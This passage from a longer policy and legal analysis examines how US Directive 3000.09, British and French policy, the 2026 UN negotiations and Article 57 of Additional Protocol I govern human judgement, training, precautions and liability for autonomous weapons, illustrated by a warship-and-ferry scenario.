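Armed forces keep many details of their training secret, but some publish the rules that the training has to satisfy. The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. States adopted a common text in September 2026 after three years of negotiations, and in November they gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding.

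### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

Neither clause defines "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States said that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and the task. It added that judgment doesn't require manual control, because people can exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

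The flexible wording can cover both a ship's gun and a loitering munition, but an inspector would find it hard to reject a weapon under that clause alone. The more specific clauses are easier to check.

| Subject | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | The services certify that operators have trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures | Hours, pass marks and how often to retrain |
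| Commanders | Training and doctrine give them, like operators, an understanding of the weapon's limits, including against an adversary | How anyone checks that they understand |
| Time and area | The weapon completes attacks within limits that match the commander's and operator's intentions | How narrow the limits should be |
| Attacks that can't stay within those limits | The weapon ends the attack or gets further input from the operator | How the weapon detects the problem |
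| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it, see the system's status, and activate or deactivate functions by clear procedures | How many seconds deactivation may take |

The duty to certify covers only operators, not the commander who orders the autonomous mode. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, three officials must also verify that training for it has demonstrably enabled people to exercise judgment, so showing that a course exists is not enough.

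The directive is weaker on software updates. A change to the system leads to new tests, and the services must review training "periodically", but no clause requires a crew to retrain before using an updated weapon.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

Under the 2012 directive, testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. In the 2023 version, the same measures "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, although the section on testing still gives the purpose of testing as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

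The new wording is more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that a system misidentifies fewer than a share $p$ of friendly aircraft. If they see no errors at all, the number of independent trials they need is:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

To show that a system makes no more than one error in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. In the earlier example based on the 2003 war, the system could misread no more than one sortie in 4,600 if half of its alarms were to be real. Showing that would take about 13,800 trials without a mistake, and the result would apply only to conditions like those of the tests.

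The directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not require the lowest possible risk. Someone therefore has to decide what level is acceptable for each weapon, and the level they choose isn't public.

### Attacks that don't go as intended

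The 2012 version required weapons to complete attacks within a suitable time. The 2023 version also requires them to stay within a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If a weapon can't keep to these limits and has lost its link to the operator, it has to end the attack because the operator can't provide input.

Limits on an autonomous weapon work best when software can measure them. A drone can compare its position with a boundary, or the time with a deadline, but it cannot check its actions against an intention that nobody entered. If it mistakes a tractor for a tank inside its permitted area, it will complete the attack without detecting a problem. Protection against that error depends on the testing requirements.

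The 2012 version also said that if an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost communications, the weapon was not to attack targets that an operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence. The practical difference may be small, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when jammed counts as autonomous under the directive's definitions and normally needs senior approval.

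The definition of an operator-supervised weapon goes further than the requirement for clear deactivation procedures, because operators must be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator of the loitering munition in the earlier example couldn't react in time to a change during the final dive, so one can argue that such a weapon isn't operator-supervised, even if it has an abort button.

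### The exemption for defence

That definition matters because operator-supervised weapons can be exempt from the directive's strictest procedure, which requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack "materiel targets" to defend crewed platforms, or bases with people on them, against saturation attacks or attacks that leave little time to react. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx are usually used for this kind of defense.

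Since 2012, the exemption has grown to include networked weapons that defend a base from another location and weapons that protect drones or uncrewed ships. The 2012 version barred exempt systems from selecting humans as targets, while the new one limits their targets to materiel. A crewed jet is materiel in the ordinary military sense, so neither wording would clearly have protected the Tornado.

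An exempt weapon is exempt only from the senior review, so the rules on training, testing, interfaces and limits still apply. Combatant commanders must keep it within the exempt uses unless they obtain approval. Without that approval, an officer couldn't, for example, take a gun approved for shooting down rockets over a base and set it to attack vehicles. For weapons that do need the review, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it if there is an urgent military need.

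### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine, which guides the staffs who plan attacks. The directive governs which weapons those staffs may have. On 5 June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of *Washington Post* reporting.

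The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon hadn't released a new version by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. It may have issued one since without drawing attention, but the 2023 version is still the latest that can be confirmed.

Congress has so far legislated mainly to keep itself informed. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of a change to the directive, and the act for 2025 requires annual reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a five-second minimum for human decisions, which would go much further because it would write into law a kind of numerical limit that the directive does not set.

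The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

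The memo describes the command's mission as building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply, and doesn't mention supervising them. But it required the officials running the project to give the services directions on career fields for robotics by 4 December, which might help with Hawley's complaint that soldiers leave their posts before they become proficient.

The heads of the services and of Special Operations Command currently certify that operators have trained. If the new command gets the "service-like authorities" that Hegseth wants, the revised directive will have to specify whether the head of that command certifies operators too. If so, the same person who must field drones quickly would also decide whether their crews are ready.

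### Britain and France

Britain's main public statement, the 2022 military AI policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be either real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operating parameters beforehand, so the policy allows much the same range of control as the American one.

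The Ministry of Defence added detailed instructions in JSP 936 in November 2024. One of the principles behind it is that the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs. JSP 936 concerns AI, so it may not cover an older automatic gun with simple software. The US directive covers such a gun because it applies to any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, however the software works.

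A House of Lords committee asked the UK government in 2023 to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. Its refusal leaves it free to adapt its policy as the technology changes, but makes it harder for Parliament to check which weapons the policy covers.

In 2021, France's defence ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as systems that can change their own rules of operation and act without the military command assessing the situation. It accepted partially autonomous ones under conditions that include the competence of their users. A Patriot battery in automatic mode follows rules that people have set, so it would presumably fall in the permitted group.

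None of these policies forbids an autonomous mode as defined here or sets a minimum time for a human to intervene. The main difference is that the United States publishes specific duties to test weapons and certify operators, and auditors could in principle check whether those duties are met.

### The UN text before the last night

The UN's expert group was working on a similar text. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for training in two clauses. Under one, states should ensure "appropriate guidance, training and instructions" for operators and everyone in the responsible chain of command. Under the other, states should train personnel to understand what the weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do in the circumstances where they expect to use it.

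The draft was clearer about training commanders than the US directive was, because it named the chain of command. But both clauses used "should", and neither set a standard. The draft also told states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", without suggesting how.

Its control measures were more specific. States should limit the types of target a weapon can engage, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of engagements. They should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement. They should also ensure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon like Harpy could satisfy the clause by destroying itself when its search ends, even if people could not deactivate it.

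By July 2026, the draft also required a weapon's functions to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). But negotiators had dropped an earlier rule that limited these weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC wanted it back because other objects can lose their military role before the weapon strikes, as when a bus that carried soldiers returns to civilian use.

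The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its two rules would still allow Patriot to attack missiles and Harpy to attack military radars.

### What states removed in September

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists many of the deletions. Human Rights Watch wanted a stronger text, but delegates' statements confirm parts of its account.

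| Subject | In the drafts | In the adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and control | Necessary for compliance with international law | Kept |
| Ethical considerations | States should give them "due regard" | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Required in July 2026 | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
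| A weapon changing its own mission parameters | Not without a human | Missing, according to France |
| Training of commanders and operators | States should provide it | Not settled by public accounts |

France described the gaps a week later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. They included limits on changing mission parameters, reviews of modified systems, the technical details of testing and the practical side of accountability. The limits on changing mission parameters are close to France's domestic red line.

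The rule on mission parameters was probably dropped in the final hours of the session. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Türkiye was still explaining its reading of paragraph 36(d) that afternoon. It said the paragraph allowed autonomous functions within parameters that a human had authorised. Earlier in the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegates to keep a measure ensuring that only a human could change a system's target and mission parameters.

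It is harder to tell what happened to the clause on training. None of the published lists of deletions includes it, and the Chair told delegates that the report contains "a broad range of risk mitigation measures", which rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects. This suggests that training survived in some form. But the lists are incomplete, and Panama complained that the report lacked some of the practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. The final report, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, would show whether the clause remains.

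The reported removal of a rule that humans must review targets identified by AI is also hard to interpret, because the December draft had no such rule. Its closest clause required a human to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's selection and attack functions. If a later draft did require a person to review each target before an attack, it would have ruled out all autonomous modes, including a ship's automatic defence against missiles. The United States would then have had a practical reason to oppose it.

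That reason doesn't explain the other cuts, because the US directive also requires technology that relevant personnel can explain and audit, and lists reliability and traceability among its principles. The State Department didn't respond to the *Post*'s questions. American diplomats may have wanted the cuts because other states could cite an international text against the United States, which can rewrite its own directive. The Pentagon was also revising the directive at the time, so the diplomats may have wanted to avoid commitments that wouldn't be in the new version.

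Even the surviving parts don't create new legal duties. Türkiye put on record that "control and human judgment" should not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), a study from the HCSS think tank in The Hague, finds that the framework also places few direct obligations on companies. It calls on states to keep reviewing the legality of a weapon whenever someone materially modifies it, one of the subjects France found missing.

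### Two more years

The states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. On 21 November the states instead agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That instrument could be a binding protocol or a text without legal force.

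Russia led the opposition to a treaty mandate. In September, its delegate said that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. In November, diplomats accused Russia of deliberately obstructing the talks, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by *The Guardian*.

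The United States was also reluctant to commit to a binding protocol, but the same diplomats said its delegation had looked for a compromise. Its September statement had favoured several more years of work, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Such exchanges could help with training, since states might compare how they certify operators without negotiating a common standard.

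The states that want a treaty thought they had discussed the subject long enough. Austria said in September that another mandate for discussion wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year negotiation. After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the missed opportunity. It still wants binding rules that ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

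Counts of the treaty's supporters vary, partly because they measure different things. In September, 76 states, including 70 members of the convention, backed negotiations on the basis of the group's work. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count from halfway through the November conference. The ICRC cites 163 states that supported an October UN resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument", but a state can support that without wanting a binding one.

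The positions of some European states are unclear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate and would work towards one that everyone could support. Britain had asked for a new mandate with broad support but had not called for a treaty.

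In September, 70 of the convention's 128 members backed negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so Russia can block a binding text again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. South Africa, which wants a treaty, and India, which wants more discussion, both warned that month against splitting the work between forums. A treaty made without Russia and the United States could set a standard for training crews and limiting weapons, but it wouldn't bind either country.

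## What the commander owes before and after activation

The UN talks may produce new rules, but a commander who activates an autonomous mode today has to follow the existing law of armed conflict. Its most detailed rules on precautions are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article assumes that people know what they are about to attack, which they don't when a weapon is in autonomous mode.

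### From one target to many possible ones

A commander who sends a weapon to look for trucks of a certain type has to make a judgement about every truck it might find, throughout the search area and until the search ends, and not just about one particular truck, as when ordering a strike on it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) would have commanders make sure beforehand that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, allowing for changes they can reasonably foresee.

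A level of confidence that is high enough for one attack may be too low for a whole class of attacks. Suppose that 99 percent of the objects that match a weapon's settings are military, and that each strike carries the same independent risk. One strike then has a 1 percent chance of hitting something civilian, but over 30 strikes the chance of at least one such hit is 26 percent.

An enemy missile remains a military objective for as long as it flies, but a truck that soldiers have borrowed can stop being one when they no longer use it. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack soldiers' trucks could easily strike similar trucks full of people fleeing.

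Calling an area military doesn't settle whether an attack there is lawful. Sari's 2026 paper on target selection cites the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whom a UN tribunal convicted of crimes during the siege of Sarajevo. The judges didn't let him justify attacks by the character of the zones where they happened, and asked who the targets were in each incident.

### What Article 57 requires

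Article 57 begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Its more specific duties raise different questions once a weapon chooses the target.

| Duty | With one chosen target | In an autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Is this truck military? | Is everything that could match the settings military, for the whole period? |
| Choose means that limit civilian harm | Which weapon would harm the fewest civilians? | Which area, duration and degree of supervision would do so? |
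| Weigh proportionality | Who is near this truck? | Who could be near anything the weapon might attack? |
| Cancel or suspend | Has this target changed? | Has anything in the area changed, and can someone still stop the weapon? |

The article also requires attackers to warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, attackers must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If a weapon ranks targets itself, people have to build that preference into its settings.

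Most of these duties require what is "feasible", meaning practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. Verification is therefore a duty of effort, and a commander can fulfil it and still hit the wrong object. Sari recounts that during the protocol's negotiation, Britain objected to a draft under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified a military objective, because it considered such an absolute duty unrealistic.

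States disagree about how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual allows an attack if this is more likely than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. A person can apply either standard to a blurred picture, but software needs a numerical threshold. Someone has to decide what score counts as reasonable certainty and check that about 95 percent of objects scored at 95 percent are military.

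Under Britain's manual, these duties apply to anyone with any discretion over the attack, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. An operator who can take a weapon out of autonomous mode has some discretion, and so must presumably take precautions too.

The ICRC adds that using an autonomous weapon can't excuse a commander from a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. If a ship's semi-automatic setting could handle a slow raid equally well and let someone check each target, the law may require the commander to use that setting. The ICRC also thinks a technical feature, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, doesn't by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

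### States outside the treaty

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India, Türkiye and Indonesia haven't joined either. Customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding, still applies to the states that haven't joined. The ICRC matches each main duty in Article 57 to a rule in its 2005 study of customary law. But the US government objected to that study's methods, so the study alone doesn't show what the United States accepts.

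The US position on precautions is fairly close to the treaty. Michael Matheson, a State Department lawyer, said in 1987 that the United States supported taking all practicable precautions to minimise incidental harm to civilians. According to Sari, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* tells attackers to review the accuracy and reliability of their information and to confirm that they are about to attack the intended target. They must believe in good faith that the target is lawful, and can't act on "mere speculation".

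In a 2006 case on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army must have "most thoroughly verified" information about a civilian's identity and activity before attacking that person for taking part in hostilities. It is harder to establish in detail what the other states outside the treaty accept.

### When the attack begins

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a ship's defensive fire counts as an attack. The definition leaves open when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins and how many attacks follow from one activation.

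Jonathan Kwik's work, which the Asser Institute has published in summary, shows that the number of attacks depends heavily on how they are counted. In one example, a commander has launched 13 attacks if each shot counts and eight if each target counts. Other methods group shots at a small cluster of targets, or treat everything that follows one activation as a single attack. A commander has to do a legal assessment before each attack, so counting every shot could make autonomous weapons unusable, while counting activations would allow a great deal of fighting on one assessment. Kwik favours a middle position.

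Proportionality depends on whether several strikes count as one attack or as separate attacks. Suppose a weapon destroys eight radars, seven in empty desert and one beside a crowded clinic. If the strikes are one attack, the commander might weigh the deaths at the clinic against the value of all eight radars. If they are separate attacks, the value of the radar beside the clinic has to justify those deaths alone. The ICRC would let a commander take the wider operation into account only when the strikes are related, for instance because together they break up an air defence system.

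The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that begins at activation. It argues that people must make the legal assessments, and that by definition they can't intervene between activation and the strike. It also points out that several rules on mines apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Sari cites a rival view, from the legal scholar Diego Mauri, that an attack takes place when the weapon releases force against a selected target.

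A crew that supervises its weapon has much the same work to do whether the attack begins at activation or when the weapon fires. In the first case, the duty to cancel or suspend the attack applies for as long as the mode is on. In the second, there is no attack to cancel for most of the watch, but the people in charge are still planning the next attack and have to verify its target.

The two views differ more when nobody can communicate with the weapon after launch. On the ICRC's view, people must complete their assessments by launch, whereas on Mauri's view, some duties arise when no human can perform them.

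### Can planning complete the verification?

Sari divides verification into four parts:

- gathering information about a possible target
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the law allows an attack on such an object
- confirming that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one that people judged lawful

People can do the legal part of verification in advance. Before launching a Harpy, they decide that hostile air defence radars are lawful targets and load the signals that identify them. The munition then gathers signals, checks how well they match the loaded ones and picks out one radar. Nobody can confirm that radar before launch, because nobody knows which one it will be. Sari concludes that people can't complete the verification at activation, and he thinks the same is true of the proportionality assessment, which depends on what surrounds the actual target.

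The Harpy plays a small part in verification because the signal it detects is itself the feature that defines the target. A weapon that recognises vehicles by their appearance must rely on learned features as proxies for the legal category. Sari bases his second example on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. In his scenario, a weapon of this kind searches for mobile air defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and tracks the chosen object until impact. Much more of the verification depends on the machine's performance here than with the Harpy.

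Sari doesn't think this makes such weapons unlawful. He argues that Article 57 binds people but doesn't require them to perform every step themselves, so a machine may perform the last step if it does so well enough. If people could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty normally requires them to take part.

He describes three options for the assessments that remain after launch. The weapon can send information to a person who decides, make the assessment itself, or break off whenever civilians might be at risk. Asking a person takes time, and current AI can't make the contextual judgements that proportionality requires. A weapon that breaks off in every such case would be lawful more often but much less useful.

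The United States emphasises human judgement, which people can exercise during planning. At the UN talks in March 2026, its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war. American diplomats argue that existing law already requires judgement where it matters, and that responsibility stays with people. They also say a fixed standard of control would put the United States at a disadvantage against opponents who ignore it.

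The *Law of War Manual* similarly places legal duties on persons, not weapons. A commander could then satisfy the duty to verify by using good information to choose a suitable class of target, area and period. But the manual accepts that planning may not always be enough and that more autonomy may call for more precautions, such as monitoring the weapon or having it switch itself off after a certain time.

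The case for planning is strong when conditions are uniform. If a commander has good evidence that only enemy missiles can trigger the weapon in a given area, that judgement applies to whichever missile arrives first, before anyone has seen it. The ICRC could give Sari the same answer. His claim about proportionality also looks too strong here, because over an empty sea the expected civilian harm is close to zero whichever missile the weapon hits.

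Planning is a weaker basis when there is little evidence about the area. A planner can rule out a scheduled ferry crossing the area, but not a fishing boat. The Danish and Norwegian manuals, which Sari cites, require forces to keep reassessing a target after it is on an approved list. Approval can go out of date even for a known building, so it can do so more easily for objects that nobody has identified.

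Sari's argument also has a difficulty, because the weapon only applies settings that people gave it earlier. If a well-tested weapon mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher, one could say that the machine failed to complete the verification, or that people did everything feasible and the mistake still happened. Because the law requires effort rather than success, both descriptions may lead to the same verdict. Sari's is the better guide for a commander because it makes the weapon's accuracy at the last step part of the legal question and doesn't end that question at activation.

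Having a person approve each target doesn't guarantee verification either. The Lieber Institute article describes Israeli operators in Gaza who often spent twenty seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system with a reported error rate of 10 percent. Israel's military has disputed press accounts of the system. If the description is accurate, a careful decision about a class of targets could involve more judgement than thousands of hurried approvals.

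### A ferry at minute 40

Suppose a warship's commander expects a missile attack and activates a defensive mode for two hours over a sector 20 kilometres wide. The settings allow the system to fire at fast, low-flying objects. At minute 40, a ferry enters the sector at about 33 kilometres an hour. It will take 36 minutes to cross, leaving at minute 76.

The protocol's detailed rules on attacks mainly protect civilians on land. For operations at sea, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which commentators read as slightly less demanding than "all feasible precautions". The San Remo Manual, a 1994 expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, is more specific. It exempts from attack ships that carry only civilian passengers, and it requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack as soon as it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive.

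The ferry moves at about 9 metres per second, too slow to match settings meant for missiles, but it could be hit by fire aimed at something else. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that decoys radar. The Phalanx fired at the chaff, and four rounds struck the Missouri.

Before activation, the commander had a duty to make a real effort to find out who might enter the sector. The commander could have identified most ferries from a timetable, a call to the port and the position signals that larger ships broadcast. If a ferry crosses every 90 minutes, at least one is certain to enter during the two hours. In that case, the commander should have chosen another sector, shortened the period or planned a pause.

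An unscheduled ferry is harder to foresee. If such ferries arrive at random about once every ten hours, the chance that one enters the area is 18 percent over two hours and 5 percent over half an hour. The commander can't rule this out, so must also decide beforehand who will watch for shipping and what they will do if a ship appears.

At minute 40, the person watching has to tell the commander, and someone has to work out whether the ferry could match the target settings or come into the line of fire. If no missile is in sight, the safest course is to switch back to having a person approve each shot until the ferry has gone. If the system allows it, the crew could instead block fire in the ferry's direction and keep autonomous mode on in other directions. They can also radio the ferry to turn away, or move the ship. The commander may weigh the loss of protection, but can't ignore the ferry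 if one of these measures is practicable.

If missiles are already approaching, the ship may need the autonomous mode to survive. The commander may keep it on if the expected harm to a ferry in the area isn't excessive compared with the advantage of stopping the missiles. A gun with a range of a few kilometres poses little danger to a ferry 15 kilometres away, but serious danger to one between the ship and a missile.

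Suppose instead that nobody is watching for shipping. The duty to cancel applies "if it becomes apparent" that an attack is unlawful. Excusing a crew because nothing became apparent while they weren't looking would reward inattention and conflict with the duty of constant care. The ICRC expects forces to keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible, and on a crewed ship with a working radar it nearly always is. The commander's failure began at activation, when they decided to run the mode for two hours without a lookout.

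The answer changes again if the weapon is on an uncrewed boat and its link fails at minute 35. Five minutes later, the commander can see the ferry but can't stop the weapon. They can still warn the ferry, ask nearby ships for help and try to restore the link. Since the law doesn't require the impossible, the main issue is what the commander chose at the start. Setting the boat to stop firing if it lost contact would have protected the ferry.

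Activating a weapon that would carry on without a link would be hard to defend if a scheduled ferry was due. But if the ferry was carrying people out of a town that was quiet when the commander activated the mode, the commander may have done everything the law required, even if passengers die.

### Putting the permission in writing

With a written order, the commander can decide in advance what should happen at minute 40 and tell the people on watch. Ships' captains do something similar in their night orders, where they tell the officer of the watch when to wake them. For an autonomous mode, the order would cover what the rules of engagement and the weapon control status leave open. The ferry case suggests what it could contain.

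| Subject | What the order settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Who may switch the mode on | The captain, or a named deputy if nobody can reach the captain |
| Limits | Targets, area, time and conditions | Missiles only, in one sector, for two hours, with a working surface radar |
| Supervision | Who watches, and for what | One operator follows air tracks and another follows shipping |
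| Reporting | What the watch reports, and when | Any civilian vessel within 5 kilometres of the sector, at once |
| Ending | What pauses or ends the permission, and who may stop the mode | A civilian vessel enters, or anyone on watch sees a reason to stop |
| Lost contact | What the crew and the weapon do | An uncrewed launcher stops firing |
| Records | What the crew keeps | Times, settings, software version, reports and reasons |

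The 5-kilometre margin gives the commander time to choose a remedy before the ferry enters the sector. At 33 kilometres an hour, the ferry needs nine minutes to cover that distance. A fast patrol boat carrying civilians would leave less time, so the margin should be based on the fastest traffic the commander expects.

It makes sense to limit activation to a few people but let many stop the mode. A wrong activation puts everyone in the sector at risk, while a wrong stop can often be reversed within seconds. During a raid, the ship might be lost in those seconds, so the order should also state who may switch the mode back on.

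Requiring the permission to be renewed every half hour would stop the commander's assessment from going out of date unnoticed. At each renewal, someone would check the shipping, the warning of attack and the state of the link. But the permission might then lapse just as missiles arrive, so the order could extend it automatically during an attack, up to a fixed limit.

Records should cover what the commander knew as well as what the weapon did. A settings log won't show whether anyone looked at the ferry timetable or considered a semi-automatic mode. The missing data from the F/A-18 shootdown show how much these records matter to inquiries, including disciplinary and criminal ones.

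A commander can't foresee everything when writing an order, and following the order isn't a complete defence. The ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own. If the order mentions only ferries and a hospital ship appears, the operator still has to report it and, if necessary, stop the weapon.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, S. Kate Devitt (2023) proposes a more elaborate document, an "advance control directive", for periods when people can't usefully intervene. In it, a commander would set out beforehand what an autonomous system may do. She takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

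The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. They would slow down simulations of fast systems so that people could follow each decision, and speed up simulations of slow ones so that people stayed alert. For the ferry case, a team could replay the two hours in ten minutes and have the ferry arrive at different moments. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has described a field manual that could supply further cases, with air, land and naval scenarios and compliance questions for each.

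Devitt lists nine subjects for a directive:

1. the system's capabilities and vulnerabilities
2. the conditions in which it will operate
3. the missions and parameters that the directive authorises
4. the legal and other rules that apply
5. the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
6. who is responsible for which functions
7. safety procedures
8. what to do with a damaged system
9. records for a later review

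The sixth entry is a useful addition to an ordinary order because it separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorised. But the list has no separate entry for who may activate the system or what ends the permission, although Devitt intends a directive to cover a specified period. She leaves others to work out the specific legal requirements, prohibitions and operational limits for each deployment.

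Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition can change quickly, and it is very hard to discuss every possibility in enough depth beforehand. She replies that an autonomous system is easier to plan for than a person, because people can limit its functions and it can't change its mind. Her reply addresses uncertainty about the weapon but not about the ferry. Her own military example also casts doubt on planning ahead. At Goose Green, in the Falklands War, a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

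The analogy also fails on consent, because a patient decides about their own body, while the commander decides about a risk to ferry passengers who have agreed to nothing. A directive can show that the commander thought carefully about that risk, but it can't make the risk acceptable on the passengers' behalf.

Devitt would require the officer who signs the directive to know the system intimately, while more senior commanders work from a summary and accept ultimate responsibility. The summary might omit an assumption that turns out to be false, such as that no ships use the sector at night. She argues that commanders who receive only partial information can't be fully responsible for what they approve. This is a reason to keep directives short enough for senior officers to read in full.

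All this preparation takes time, so it suits a planned patrol in the open ocean better than a ship with ten minutes' warning of an attack. A captain with so little time could use a directive written earlier for similar waters, but would still have to find out whether a ferry was due.

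## Who is liable when the weapon strikes the wrong target

When a weapon in autonomous mode kills the wrong people, four kinds of accountability can apply, and each has its own test.

| Kind | Who answers | What the accuser must show | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commander's own crime | The commander | A forbidden attack and a guilty state of mind | Prison |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime that the superior failed to prevent or punish | Prison |
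| Military discipline | Anyone in the armed forces | A breach of duty or, for loss of command, only that superiors have lost confidence | Reprimand, lost pay or loss of command |
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of international law by someone who acts for the state | Compensation or another remedy |

A commander who has committed no crime can still lose command of a ship, and a state may owe compensation for an attack even if no court could convict anyone.

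### The commander's own crime

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) explains which states of mind can make a wrongful attack a war crime. People act with intent when they mean to cause the forbidden result, and with knowledge when they are practically certain it will follow. They are reckless if they see the risk and take it without justification, and negligent if they miss a risk that a careful person would have seen.

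Suppose a commander sends a weapon to find and attack army trucks on a road that civilians also use, and it kills civilians. The last two columns show whether the commander could be guilty under Additional Protocol I and under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

| What the commander thinks or does | State of mind | Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
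| Wants the weapon to hit civilians | Intent | Yes | Yes |
| Knows that only civilian trucks are on the road and that the weapon will attack them | Knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Knows that the weapon sometimes confuses the two, and launches it without checking who is there | Recklessness | Probably | Probably not |
| Never reads the test results | Negligence | No | No |
| Relies on thorough tests, and the weapon fails in a new way | None of these | No | No |

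Protocol I requires a "wilful" act, which the ICRC and international tribunals take to include recklessness, but the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge", which many scholars think excludes recklessness. Some countries go further than either treaty and punish certain negligent war crimes under their own law.

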